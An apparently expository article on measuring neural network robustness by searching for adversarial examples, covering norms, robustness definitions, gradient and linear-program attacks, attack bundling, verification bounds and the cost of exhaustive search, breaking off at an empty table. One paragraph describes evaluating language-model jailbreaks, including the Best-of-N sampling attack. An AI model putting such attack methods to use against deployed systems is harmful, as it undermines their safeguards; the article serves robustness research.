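# Estimating Neural Network Robustness by Searching for Adversarial Examples

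## Adversarial examples and the distance to the nearest one

An adversarial example is an input close to one that a neural network classifies correctly, but to which the network gives a different label. The usual illustration is an image with pixel values altered too slightly for anyone to notice. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph that a network labels "automobile" and an altered copy that it labels "truck", with no pixel value changed by more than 3 on a scale from 0 to 255.

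The distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example measures how robust the network is at that image. No practical formula gives this distance for networks of realistic size, so researchers estimate it with search algorithms called attacks, which look for small changes to the image that make the network get it wrong.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in 2013, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. They searched for small changes to an image that raised a network's prediction error, and found that imperceptible ones could change its answer. The same altered image often misled networks with other architectures or training data, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) recounted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Researchers at first attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow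 and colleagues argued instead that networks behave too much like linear functions, in which small changes to very many variables can add up to a large change in the output. Theoretical work on the question continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Images as points

An image reaches a network as a list of numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, holds grey images of 28 × 28 pixels, so each image is a point x with n = 784 coordinates. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, which makes 3,072 coordinates. A classifier is a function f that turns such a point into scores, one for each class. Its label is the class with the highest score:

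label(x) = argmaxₖ fₖ(x)

Suppose the network correctly assigns x to class c. As x is perturbed, its label stays c as long as the margin f_c(x) − f_j(x) is positive for every other class j. The decision boundary is the set of points where the smallest margin is zero, meaning c ties with another class. An attack must cross this boundary to change the label.

Image files usually store each value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. Many papers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues reason that a sensible classifier should not respond to changes smaller than this, which suggests a minimum standard for robustness.

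To say how large a change is, one needs a norm, a rule that turns the list of pixel changes δ into a single number. Take an image of four pixels and the change δ = (3, 0, −4, 0):

| Norm | Rule | Size of δ, scale 0–255 | Size of δ, scale 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 7 | 0.027 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | 5 | 0.020 |
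| L∞ | largest absolute change | 4 | 0.016 |

L0 is not strictly a norm, but researchers treat it as one. The choice of norm greatly affects the measured distance. Turning one black MNIST pixel white changes the image by 1 in L0 and 255 in L∞. Brightening all 784 pixels by one step changes it by 784 in L0, 28 in L2 and 1 in L∞.

With a norm in hand, Bastani and colleagues define robustness at a point. They use L∞, though the definition works for any norm. A network f is (x, ε)-robust if it gives every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε the same label as x. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that an evaluation allows. The pointwise robustness of f at x is the budget at which this first fails:

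ρ(f, x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x, ε)-robust }

The formula uses an infimum instead of a minimum because the classes are merely tied on the boundary, and the label may not change until just beyond it. Names for this distance vary. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call it the minimum adversarial distortion.

### A distance that can be worked out exactly

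For a linear classifier, ρ has a formula. Suppose the classifier computes a score w·x + b and assigns one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. Let w = (3, −1, 2) and b = −1, and let the input coordinates take any real value. The input x = (1, 1, 0.5) then has a score of 3 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

Now allow every coordinate to move by at most ε. To bring the score down as fast as possible, lower the first coordinate, raise the second (its weight is negative) and lower the third. These moves take 3ε, ε and 2ε off the score, 6ε in all, and no other change within the budget takes off more. The score reaches zero when 6ε = 2. So the L∞ distance to the boundary is

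ρ = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁ = 2/6 = 1/3

and the nearest boundary point is x − ⅓·sign(w) = (2/3, 4/3, 1/6). Its score is 2 − 4/3 + 1/3 − 1 = 0, as it should be.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves more generally that for any Lp norm with p ≥ 1, the distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which implies that a change δ can move the score by at most ‖δ‖_p · ‖w‖_q. In the example, the L2 distance is 2/√14, about 0.53, and the shortest change is perpendicular to the boundary. The L1 distance is 2/3, reached by changing only the first coordinate, which has the largest weight. With more than two classes, there is one such boundary between the predicted class and each other class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) divides each margin by the norm of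 the difference between the two classes' weight vectors and takes the smallest result.

This result depends on the assumption that inputs are unbounded. The nearest point has a second coordinate of 4/3, which no pixel on a 0–1 scale can have. If all three coordinates must stay between 0 and 1, the second is already at its maximum and cannot increase. The other two can together lower the score by only 5ε, so the distance grows to 0.4, at the point (0.6, 1, 0.1). For real pixels, the formula therefore gives a lower bound on the true distance.

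It also shows why images are easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if the weights have average size m, changing each of n pixel values by ε can shift the score by εmn. The L∞ size of the change stays at ε however large n is. At ε = 1/255, the shift is about 3 times the average weight for an MNIST image and about 12 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and tested it with a larger ε of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% after the worst-case change, though people can still read such digits without difficulty.

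### Gradients, and networks that are linear in pieces

In a linear classifier the weight vector w lists how fast the score moves with each pixel. A neural network has no single w. At a typical input x, however, its margin has a gradient, a list of n slopes with one for each pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. For a small change δ,

margin(x + δ) ≈ margin(x) + gradient · δ

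A searcher can therefore read from the gradient which way to move each pixel (the sign of its slope) and how much effect the move has (the slope's size). Substituting the gradient for w in the linear formula gives a first estimate of ρ, whose accuracy depends on how far the network stays linear.

That question has a precise form for networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A network consists of units in layers, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and passes the result u through an activation function. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) describes the ReLU, which outputs max(0, u), as the most commonly used activation function today. The unit is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, any number of layers would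 reduce to one function of the form Wx + b.

Suppose one fixes which units are active. An inactive unit contributes nothing and an active one passes its sum along unchanged, so only sums of sums remain. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) contains a short derivation with matrices. For a network with one hidden layer it comes to

f(x) = W₂ S(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. While S stays the same, f is linear in x (up to an added constant). The inputs that share one pattern of active and inactive units make up a linear region. Each unit's state amounts to a linear inequality on x within the region, so the region is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides.

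Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, illustrate a network with two inputs and three units in its first layer. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and the three lines divide the input plane into seven regions. A single unit in the second layer switches along a line that bends wherever it crosses one of the first three. This line cuts six of the seven regions in two, making thirteen regions in total.

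A bend of this kind can send a searcher the wrong way. Consider a network with one input and two ReLU units, whose score is

s(x) = max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1) − 0.5

with one class where s is positive and the other where it is negative. The slope is 0 below x = 0, then 1 up to x = 1, and −3 after that. At x = 0.9 the score is 0.4 and the slope is 1, so the linear formula puts the boundary 0.4 away, to the left, at x = 0.5. There is indeed a boundary there. But to the right the score rises only until x = 1 and then drops steeply, reaching zero at x ≈ 1.17. The nearest adversarial examples lie just beyond that point, about 0.27 away, in the direction that the gradient at 0.9 advises against.

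Gradients also give a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Weng and colleagues prove that this distance is at least the margin divided by the largest gradient norm in the area (the L1 norm for L∞ distance). In the toy network, the margin is 0.4 and the largest gradient norm is 3, so the bound is about 0.13, about half the true distance of 0.27. The largest gradient norm is hard to find in a large network, so Weng and colleagues estimate it from samples.

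### From one image to a test set

The value of ρ belongs to one input. To describe a whole network, Bastani and colleagues propose two statistics over inputs x drawn from the data. The adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with an adversarial example within the budget, and the adversarial severity is the average distance among those inputs alone:

φ(f, ε) = Pr[ ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ]

μ(f, ε) = E[ ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ]

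A small μ is bad because it means that very small changes are enough at the inputs where the network fails. Bastani and colleagues consider the frequency usually more important than μ.

Most papers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. For N test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ,

A(ε) = (1/N) · (number of inputs with dᵢ > ε)

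where dᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to the nearest input that the network does not label yᵢ. If the network already gets xᵢ wrong, dᵢ is zero, so A(0) is ordinary accuracy. If it gets every test input right, dᵢ equals ρ(f, xᵢ) throughout and A(ε) = 1 − φ(f, ε). In practice an evaluation can only count the changes that somebody tried. Plotting A(ε) against ε gives what Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call the robustness–perturbation curve.

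Two such curves can cross. Imagine two networks that classify the same five images correctly, with these L∞ distances on the 0–255 scale:

| Network | Distances to the nearest adversarial example | A(0) | A(8) | A(20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 6, 10, 25, 40 | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Q | 9, 9, 12, 15, 18 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At a budget of 8, Q is perfectly robust and P is not, but at 20, P is more robust than Q. Q still has the better severity at 20, because its failures are 12.6 away on average, compared with only 6 for P.

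The ranking of real networks can also reverse as the budget changes. Risse and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. At an L∞ budget of 1/255, a network trained on adversarial examples had a robust accuracy of 62%, and one trained with a loss designed to give provable robustness had 57%. At 4/255 the figures were 32% and 43%, and at 8/255 they were 8% and 27%. (All of these come from attacks, so the true values may be lower.) Risse and colleagues also prove that a ranking can reverse any number of times. Given any two finite sets of positive budgets with none in common, one can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier has higher robust accuracy at every budget in one set and the second at every budget in the other.

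For this reason, *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting the whole curve instead of a single value. Researchers still habitually pick one budget, but the choice affects how defences rank. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences (networks built or trained to resist attacks) at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Rankings also depend on the norm. When they scored whole curves, the defence that came first under L∞ fell into the bottom half under L0, L1 and L2.

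### Changes that a person would ignore

All these definitions rest on the informal idea that a change a person would ignore should not alter the label. The norm ball, which is the set of inputs within ε of x, only approximates this idea. A person might care about some changes that stay within the ball and ignore some that fall outside it.

Some changes that people ignore fall far outside the ball. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows a CIFAR-10 picture of a car, rotated by at most 30° and shifted by at most 3 pixels. People can still see a car, but a ResNet, a widely used type of image classifier, labels it as a dog. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel changes some pixel values by the full range, so the moved picture can be about as far from the original in L∞ as two images can get. A network could therefore be robust throughout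 any usual L∞ ball and still misclassify the moved picture.

A ball can also be too large for its data. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distances between images of different classes, on the 0–1 scale. In MNIST, the closest pair in their sample is 0.88 apart, so the common budget of 0.3 seems reasonable. In a collection of German traffic signs, the closest pair is 0.07 apart. Balls around those two images overlap once ε reaches 0.035, about 9/255. No classifier can give a point in the overlap both labels, so a failure there would not usefully count against the network.

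A fixed budget also gives people a target when they train networks. Risse and colleagues warn that training can move the decision boundary to just beyond ε, which gives good robust accuracy at that budget but little protection beyond it. In networks trained for robustness on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, they found curves that change slope at roughly the training budget, which may be a sign that the boundary has moved this way.

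## What a successful search proves and what a failed one leaves open

Suppose an attack returns an image x′ at distance d from x, and the network labels the two images differently. The network is then not (x, ε)-robust for any budget ε ≥ d, so ρ(f, x) ≤ d. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on both images and measuring the distance, regardless of how the attack works or whether its code has bugs. A failed attack yields only a list of images it tried, all with the original label. The ball contains far more images that the attack didn't try, and those could have any label.

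The one-input network above illustrates both outcomes. At x = 0.9, the gradient sends the search left, although the nearest adversarial examples are on the right. With a budget of 0.5, the search crosses the boundary at x = 0.5, which shows that ρ is at most about 0.4. With a budget of 0.3, it can only reach x = 0.6, where the score is still 0.1, so it fails. But x = 1.2 is also within that budget and is adversarial, with a score of −0.1.

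A found example counts only if it is a legitimate input and its new label is wrong. This is usually easy to check with an image classifier, but it can be the hard part with a language model. Evaluators often ask a second language model to judge whether a response is harmful, and they count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of many sampled responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that such judges make enough mistakes to change how the attacks rank. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which keeps sampling until an attempt succeeds, appeared to be the most successful attack but had the lowest success rate once the judge's false alarms were removed.

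### Errors in one direction

Write ρ̂(x) for the smallest distance at which an attack found an adversarial example, and set it to infinity if the attack found none. Then ρ̂(x) ≥ ρ(x) at every input. Any input with ρ̂ ≤ ε must also have ρ ≤ ε, so on a given set of test inputs

estimated φ(ε) ≤ true φ(ε)

estimated A(ε) ≥ true A(ε)

The adversarial frequency measured with an attack is therefore a lower bound on the true value, and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) scores networks with AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench also uses, and describes the result as an upper bound because somebody may yet discover a stronger attack.

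An estimate of adversarial severity can be too high or too low, because it averages only over the inputs where the search succeeded. Network P in the earlier example has a severity of 6 at a budget of 20, the average distance of its adversarial examples at 2, 6 and 10. An attack that finds only the example at 2 gives a severity of 2, which makes the network look less robust than it is, while one that finds only the example at 10 makes it look more robust.

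Judging the size of the error also requires a lower bound on the fraction of images that are robust. A verifier provides one by proving that some of the images have no adversarial example within the budget. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), the robust fraction is at most 1 − E₁, where E₁ is the fraction of images on which an attack succeeds, and at least the fraction that the verifier proves robust.

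Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, computed such intervals for small MNIST networks. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps within the budget, and a complete verifier, a program that settles each image one way or the other if it has enough time. They gave it an hour per image. These are the resulting bounds on robust accuracy, with budgets on the 0–1 scale:

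| Training | Budget | Upper bound from PGD | Upper bound from verifier | Lower bound from verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 46.6% | 46.6% | 6.0% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 88.5% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 86.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

In the last row, the verifier finished every image, so the true value is known, and PGD overstated it by only about one percentage point. In the first row, the true value could be anywhere between 6% and 47%. PGD may have been just as accurate there, but we can't tell from these figures.

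### Combining attacks

When several attacks have run on the same images, the best estimate for each image is the smallest distance that any of them found. An extra attack can lower this minimum or leave it alone, and it can never push it below ρ, since an actual example stands behind every distance. Here are some invented results on the 0–255 scale:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller distance |
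|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | none found | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | none found | 6 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 8 | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Many papers would report 50% accuracy here, the result of the more damaging attack. In *New CleverHans Feature*, Goodfellow (2018) argued for reporting 25%, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, and called the method attack bundling. The two figures can differ by almost 100 percentage points. If each of n attacks fools the network on a different one of n images, accuracy is 1 − 1/n under each attack alone and 0 under the bundle. Running one attack from several random starting points is also a form of bundling.

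Averaging error rates over several attacks understates the error rate an attacker can cause. If three attacks produce error rates of 3%, 11% and 99%, the average is 38%, but a real attacker would use the third. *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis* (2019) objected to averages of this kind in DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences.

Combining attacks helps more when they differ more from one another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that two popular gradient attacks are nearly identical apart from a random first step, so running both is less useful than pairing either with a different kind of attack.

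### From a fixed budget to a distance

Many attacks take a budget ε and either return some adversarial example within it, not necessarily the nearest, or give up. Binary search over ε turns such an attack into an estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, starts from some ε, doubles it after a failure and halves it after a success. Once one budget has failed and a larger one has succeeded, it tries the midpoint, keeps the half where the outcome changes, and repeats. It allows ten runs in all and divides 2,000 queries among them (a query is one forward or backward pass through the network).

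Suppose the true distance ρ is 5.3, but the attack succeeds only from 5.7 upwards. A search that starts at 8 succeeds, fails at 4, succeeds at 6, and fails at 5 and 5.5. After ten runs, the interval from 4 to 8 has halved eight times and is only 1/64 wide, but it has closed in on 5.7. The upper end is a proven upper bound on ρ, while the lower end is only the largest budget at which this attack failed. More runs would locate 5.7 more precisely but would not bring the estimate closer to 5.3.

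Binary search also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget will succeed at every larger one. A larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one, but the attack may still miss them. For example, an attack that always moves by the full budget might jump over a thin strip where the label changes. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the success rate rises with the budget. Measuring the distance to each example as it is found also helps, because if a run at budget 8 returns one at distance 6.1, the upper end of the search range can drop to 6.1 immediately.

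When the binary search uses a verifier instead of an attack, the lower end of the range is the proven one. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) doubles and bisects ε in this way for networks with two-valued weights. Its solver has a time limit, so the upper end may only be a value of ε at which the solver ran out of time. Salman and colleagues ran both kinds of binary search on ten MNIST images, using faster verifiers that can fail to prove a true statement. For networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the distance found with PGD was 1.5 to 5 times the proven lower bound.

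### From "none found" to "robust"

People often conclude that a network is robust because a search found no adversarial examples. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The attack ran correctly, on the same network that people will use.
2. If any change within the budget altered the label of a test input, the attack would have found one.
3. The budget covers all the changes that ought to leave the label alone.
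4. The test inputs represent the inputs that the network will meet.

A search can fail because of a mistake in the code, even if the network is not robust. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable error in applying them. They recommend giving the attack access to the complete defence, including any processing before or after the network. They also recommend trying a very large budget, at which accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. If it does not, the attack is broken. Passing these checks makes it more likely that the attack ran correctly but does not prove it.

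The hardest claim to justify is that the attack would have found any adversarial example that exists. This is guaranteed if the search covers every candidate or a complete verifier finishes. Otherwise it is a judgement about the attack. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because proving it means showing that no attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of. Trying many random changes does not help much. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A determined search could do far better if its designers know the defence and adapt the attack to it. Standard attacks with standard settings may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as gradients that the defence has made useless. For text classifiers, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) advises researchers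 to publish failed attacks with the search procedure, and not to present them as evidence of robustness against every possible paraphrase.

No search can show that the budget covers the right changes, because that depends on which changes people would ignore. Someone who cares about rotations has to search over them or claim robustness only to changes within the stated norm and budget.

Ordinary statistics can partly justify generalizing from test inputs to new ones. If the test images are a random sample of those the network will receive, and an attack fools it on 7% of 10,000 images, the standard error of that rate is about a quarter of a percentage point. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) uses learning theory to calculate how many sampled points one must check to support a probabilistic claim about the whole network. Carlini and colleagues note that even a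 formal proof for each test image does not cover other images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) observes that an average, such as a robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255, gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

### Measuring robustness with a linear program

In the mid-2010s, researchers typically trained a network on adversarial examples from one algorithm and then measured its robustness with the same algorithm. Bastani and colleagues suspected networks might be learning to resist that algorithm's examples and little else. To test this, they needed a second way to estimate ρ.

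An exact description of the problem treats each ReLU unit, with input u and output v, as either inactive (u ≤ 0, v = 0) or active (u ≥ 0, v = u), and everything else as a linear equation. Finding the nearest image with a different label therefore means minimising a distance subject to linear constraints and one either/or choice per unit. With N units there are up to 2ᴺ combinations, which makes the exact problem intractable for all but small networks.

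Bastani and colleagues fixed every choice to the one that holds at the original image x. This confines the search to the linear region around x and leaves a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. For a target class j it is:

- minimise t over all images x′, such that
- |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ t for every pixel i,
- every unit keeps the state (active or inactive) that it has at x, and
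- fⱼ(x′) ≥ fₖ(x′) for every class k.

The smallest t is the L∞ distance from x to the nearest point in the region at which class j has the highest score or ties for it. An exact answer would also need the minimum over all the wrong classes, nine of them for MNIST. To save time, they tried only the class with the second-highest score at x. Searching only one region and trying only one class both remove candidates, so the result can be too large but never too small. In the one-input network above, the region around x = 0.9 runs from 0 to 1. The program would find the boundary at 0.5 and return 0.4, because the closer boundary at 1.17 is in the next region.

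Most of the program's many constraints don't affect the solution, so the solver starts with only the equations, checks which inequalities the answer violates, adds those and solves again. On LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, this cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

The solution lies where two classes tie, so rounding its pixels to whole numbers often restored the original label. For the images they used in training, Bastani and colleagues therefore required the target class to score at least 3 higher than any other class.

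They compared the linear program with the search that Szegedy and colleagues had used, which took about as long. That search minimises the network's loss for the target class plus c times the size of the change, using a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS, and adjusts c to find a small change that works. Bastani and colleagues also fine-tuned LeNet, meaning that they trained it further, on adversarial examples from each search. One round consisted of generating examples for the training images and training on them. The budget was 20 on the 0–255 scale:

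| Network | Accuracy | Frequency, L-BFGS | Frequency, linear program | Severity, L-BFGS | Severity, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on linear program, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
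| Fine-tuned on linear program, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

On the original network, the linear program found more than five times as many adversarial examples as L-BFGS. The one-step gradient method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, which moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction given by the gradient, found one example in the 10,000 test images. An estimate based on that method alone would have put the adversarial frequency at 0.01%, when the true value was at least 7.15%.

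Two rounds of fine-tuning on L-BFGS examples reduced the frequency by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, from 1.32% to 0.99%, but by only a fortieth when measured with the linear program, from 7.15% to 6.97%. The network had improved noticeably against the search used in its training, but the linear program could still find adversarial examples nearly as often as before.

Fine-tuning on the linear program's examples did better. It lowered the linear program's figure by 30% and the L-BFGS figure by 15%, which suggests that some of the gain was general. Still, each network had the lower frequency under the search that supplied its training examples. L-BFGS gives 0.99% for the network trained on its examples and 1.12% for the other, but this difference is only 13 images in 10,000, so it is weak evidence by itself. All these frequencies are also lower bounds, so they don't strictly establish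 which network is more robust. The true value for the last network in the table is at least 5.03%, and it could be higher than 6.97%.

Bastani and colleagues also applied the linear program to network-in-network, a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network, which took 10 to 15 seconds per image on an eight-core processor. The network classified 91.31% of test images correctly, but the program found adversarial examples within the budget for 61.5% of them, at an average distance of only 2.82. One round of fine-tuning lowered the frequency to 59.6% and raised the average distance to 3.88, while accuracy fell to 90.35%. They did not report L-BFGS results for this network.

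A network can become fitted to the search used to test it. Suppose someone trains the one-input network on the example that the leftward search finds near 0.5, and the training moves the boundary there to 0.1 without affecting the one at 1.17. The same search now gives a distance of 0.8 instead of 0.4, but ρ is still 0.27. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues advise against testing a network only with the attack used in its training, even if that attack is the strongest one known. The attack is probably no longer the strongest against a network trained to resist it.

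## How many inputs an exhaustive search must test

If a search tests every image within the budget and finds no adversarial example, then none exists within that budget. Such a search needs no gradients or knowledge of how the network works, but its feasibility depends on the number of images to test. With 8-bit pixels, that number is finite. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) use this fact in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* to justify searching in discrete steps. They call a search in steps of one unit "exhaustive, albeit impractical".

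### Counting the images in a region

Let the budget be k levels in L∞, on the 0–255 scale. Each pixel value can go down by as many as k levels, stay the same, or go up by as many as k, which makes 2k + 1 settings. The values change independently, so the settings multiply. An image with d values has up to

(2k + 1)^d

candidates, including the original. An image of two grey pixels has 3 × 3 = 9 candidates at k = 1. To write a larger count as a power of ten, multiply d by the logarithm of 2k + 1. For MNIST at k = 20 this gives 784 × 1.6128 ≈ 1264.4, so there are more than 10^1264 candidates.

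| Images | Values, d | Budget, k | Candidates | Years at 100,000 queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 20 | 41^784 ≈ 10^1264 | 10^1252 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8 | 17^3072 ≈ 10^3780 | 10^3767 |
| Colour, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4 | 9^150528 ≈ 10^143640 | 10^143628 |

These are upper limits, because a pixel can't go below 0 or above 255. A pixel of value v has min(255, v + k) − max(0, v − k) + 1 possible settings. At k = 20, that is 41 for a mid-grey pixel, 26 for a pixel of value 5 and 21 for a black pixel. This range limit matters for MNIST, where most of each image is black background. An image with 634 black or white pixels and 150 mid-grey ones has 21^634 × 41^150 candidates, about 10^1080. If every pixel were black or white, there would still be 21^784 candidates, about 4 × 10^1036.

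Shrinking the budget to a single level leaves 3^784 candidates for MNIST, about 10^374. Testing only the corners of the region, where every value moves up or down by the full budget, also cuts the count. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, count 2^d corners, which is about 10^925 for CIFAR-10. They examined 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack and found that only 70% of the changes were at the full budget, so even a complete search of the corners could miss adversarial examples.

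### Why faster hardware does not help

A computer that makes 100,000 queries per second can test about 3 × 10^12 candidates a year. One that is a million times faster would shorten the MNIST search from 10^1252 years to 10^1246. A shortcut that ruled out all but one candidate in a million would shorten it by the same factor.

Suppose the search may change only a few chosen pixels of an MNIST image, each by up to 20 levels in either direction. The slower computer can test every combination for six pixels in 13 hours, but a seventh pixel multiplies the work by 41, so the search takes more than three weeks. The faster computer is a million times as fast, yet in one day it can finish only nine of the image's 784 pixels, three more than the slower one.

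No conceivable machine could finish an exhaustive search. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each had tested one input every Planck time (about 5 × 10^−44 seconds) since the Big Bang, together they would have tested about 10^141 inputs.

The number of candidates also grows steeply with the budget. Going from k = 19 to k = 20 multiplies the number of MNIST candidates by (41/39)^784, about 10^17. Almost all the images in the region therefore lie in its outermost layer, where at least one pixel has changed by the full 20 levels.

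A search can stop as soon as it finds an adversarial example, which may happen early if they are common. But on a robust network it has to test every input on the list, and proving robustness is the main reason to want an exhaustive search.

### Covering continuous inputs with a grid

Networks accept real numbers, and not every input comes in 8-bit steps. A region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points. A finite search can still cover it if there is a limit on how fast the network's margin changes. Suppose that for any two points x and y in the region,

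|margin(x) − margin(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

L is a Lipschitz constant, such as the largest gradient norm in Weng and colleagues' lower bound. As in that bound, a single query at x determines the label of every point closer to x than margin(x)/L.

An exhaustive search can cover an L∞ ball of radius ε by dividing it into cubes of side h and testing the centre of each. Every point in a cube is within h/2 of its centre. If the margin at every centre exceeds Lh/2, the ball contains no adversarial examples.

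The score of the one-input network from the first section never changes faster than 3 per unit. To check every input within 0.2 of x = 0.9, we can divide the range from 0.7 to 1.1 into four pieces of width 0.1. The scores at their centres are 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.35. Every input in a piece is within 0.05 of its centre, so its score differs from the centre's by at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. All four scores exceed 0.15, so four queries prove that the label never changes in this range.

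With d inputs, the same division needs 4^d queries, since every combination of pieces is a separate cube. An MNIST image would need about 10^472. In general the number is (2ε/h)^d, and h has to shrink as L grows or as the margins get smaller. The Lipschitz constant makes the search finite, but the number of queries still grows exponentially with d.

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use such a grid to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They prove that if the margins at the grid points are large enough for the spacing τ, the distance to the nearest adversarial grid point exceeds the true distance by at most τ/2 in L∞. In L2 the error can reach half the diagonal of a cell, or 14τ for an MNIST image. The margin condition is hard to meet because margins fall to zero at the decision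 boundary, so grid points very close to the boundary can fail it however fine the grid is.

Choosing the test points more cleverly does not help in the worst case if the search uses only L and the results of its queries. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) gives the standard proof for the task of finding a function's minimum to within some tolerance t. Suppose every query returns zero. If the balls of radius t/L around the tested points do not cover the region, a function that is zero at every tested point could dip below −t in a gap, and the search would not detect it. Any method that guarantees success therefore needs as many queries as a grid, give or take one, and this number grows as (L/t)^d.

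Using gradients does not make an exhaustive search feasible, because the hidden dip in a smooth function can also be smooth and have zero gradient at every tested point. Benning shows that smoothness (a Lipschitz constant for the gradient) roughly halves the exponent, from d to d/2, because a smooth dip has to be wider to reach the same depth. For MNIST, the exponent would still be 392.

Exhaustive search becomes infeasible well before d reaches the size of an image. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) gives an example with 11 inputs between 0 and 1, a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a tolerance of 0.01. The grid has 101^11 points, about 10^22, and testing them at 100,000 a second would take 3.5 billion years. Some algorithms save queries by skipping any point that, given L, could not improve on the best result so far. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues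 (2024) prove in *LIPO+* that one family of these algorithms quickly becomes no better than random testing as d grows.

### Images and sensor readings that a search can enumerate

Exhaustive search works when few values can change. If an attacker may replace one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image with any colour, there are 1,024 positions and 2^24 colours, or about 1.7 × 10^10 candidates. Testing them all takes about two days at 100,000 a second. With two pixels, there are 523,776 pairs of positions and 2^48 pairs of colours, or about 1.5 × 10^20 candidates, which would take about 47 million years at the same rate. The best-known one-pixel attack, from *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), instead uses an evolutionary search that needs only tens of thousands of queries.

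Grey images allow slightly more, because each pixel has only 256 possible values:

| Pixels changed | MNIST candidates | Time | CIFAR-10 candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
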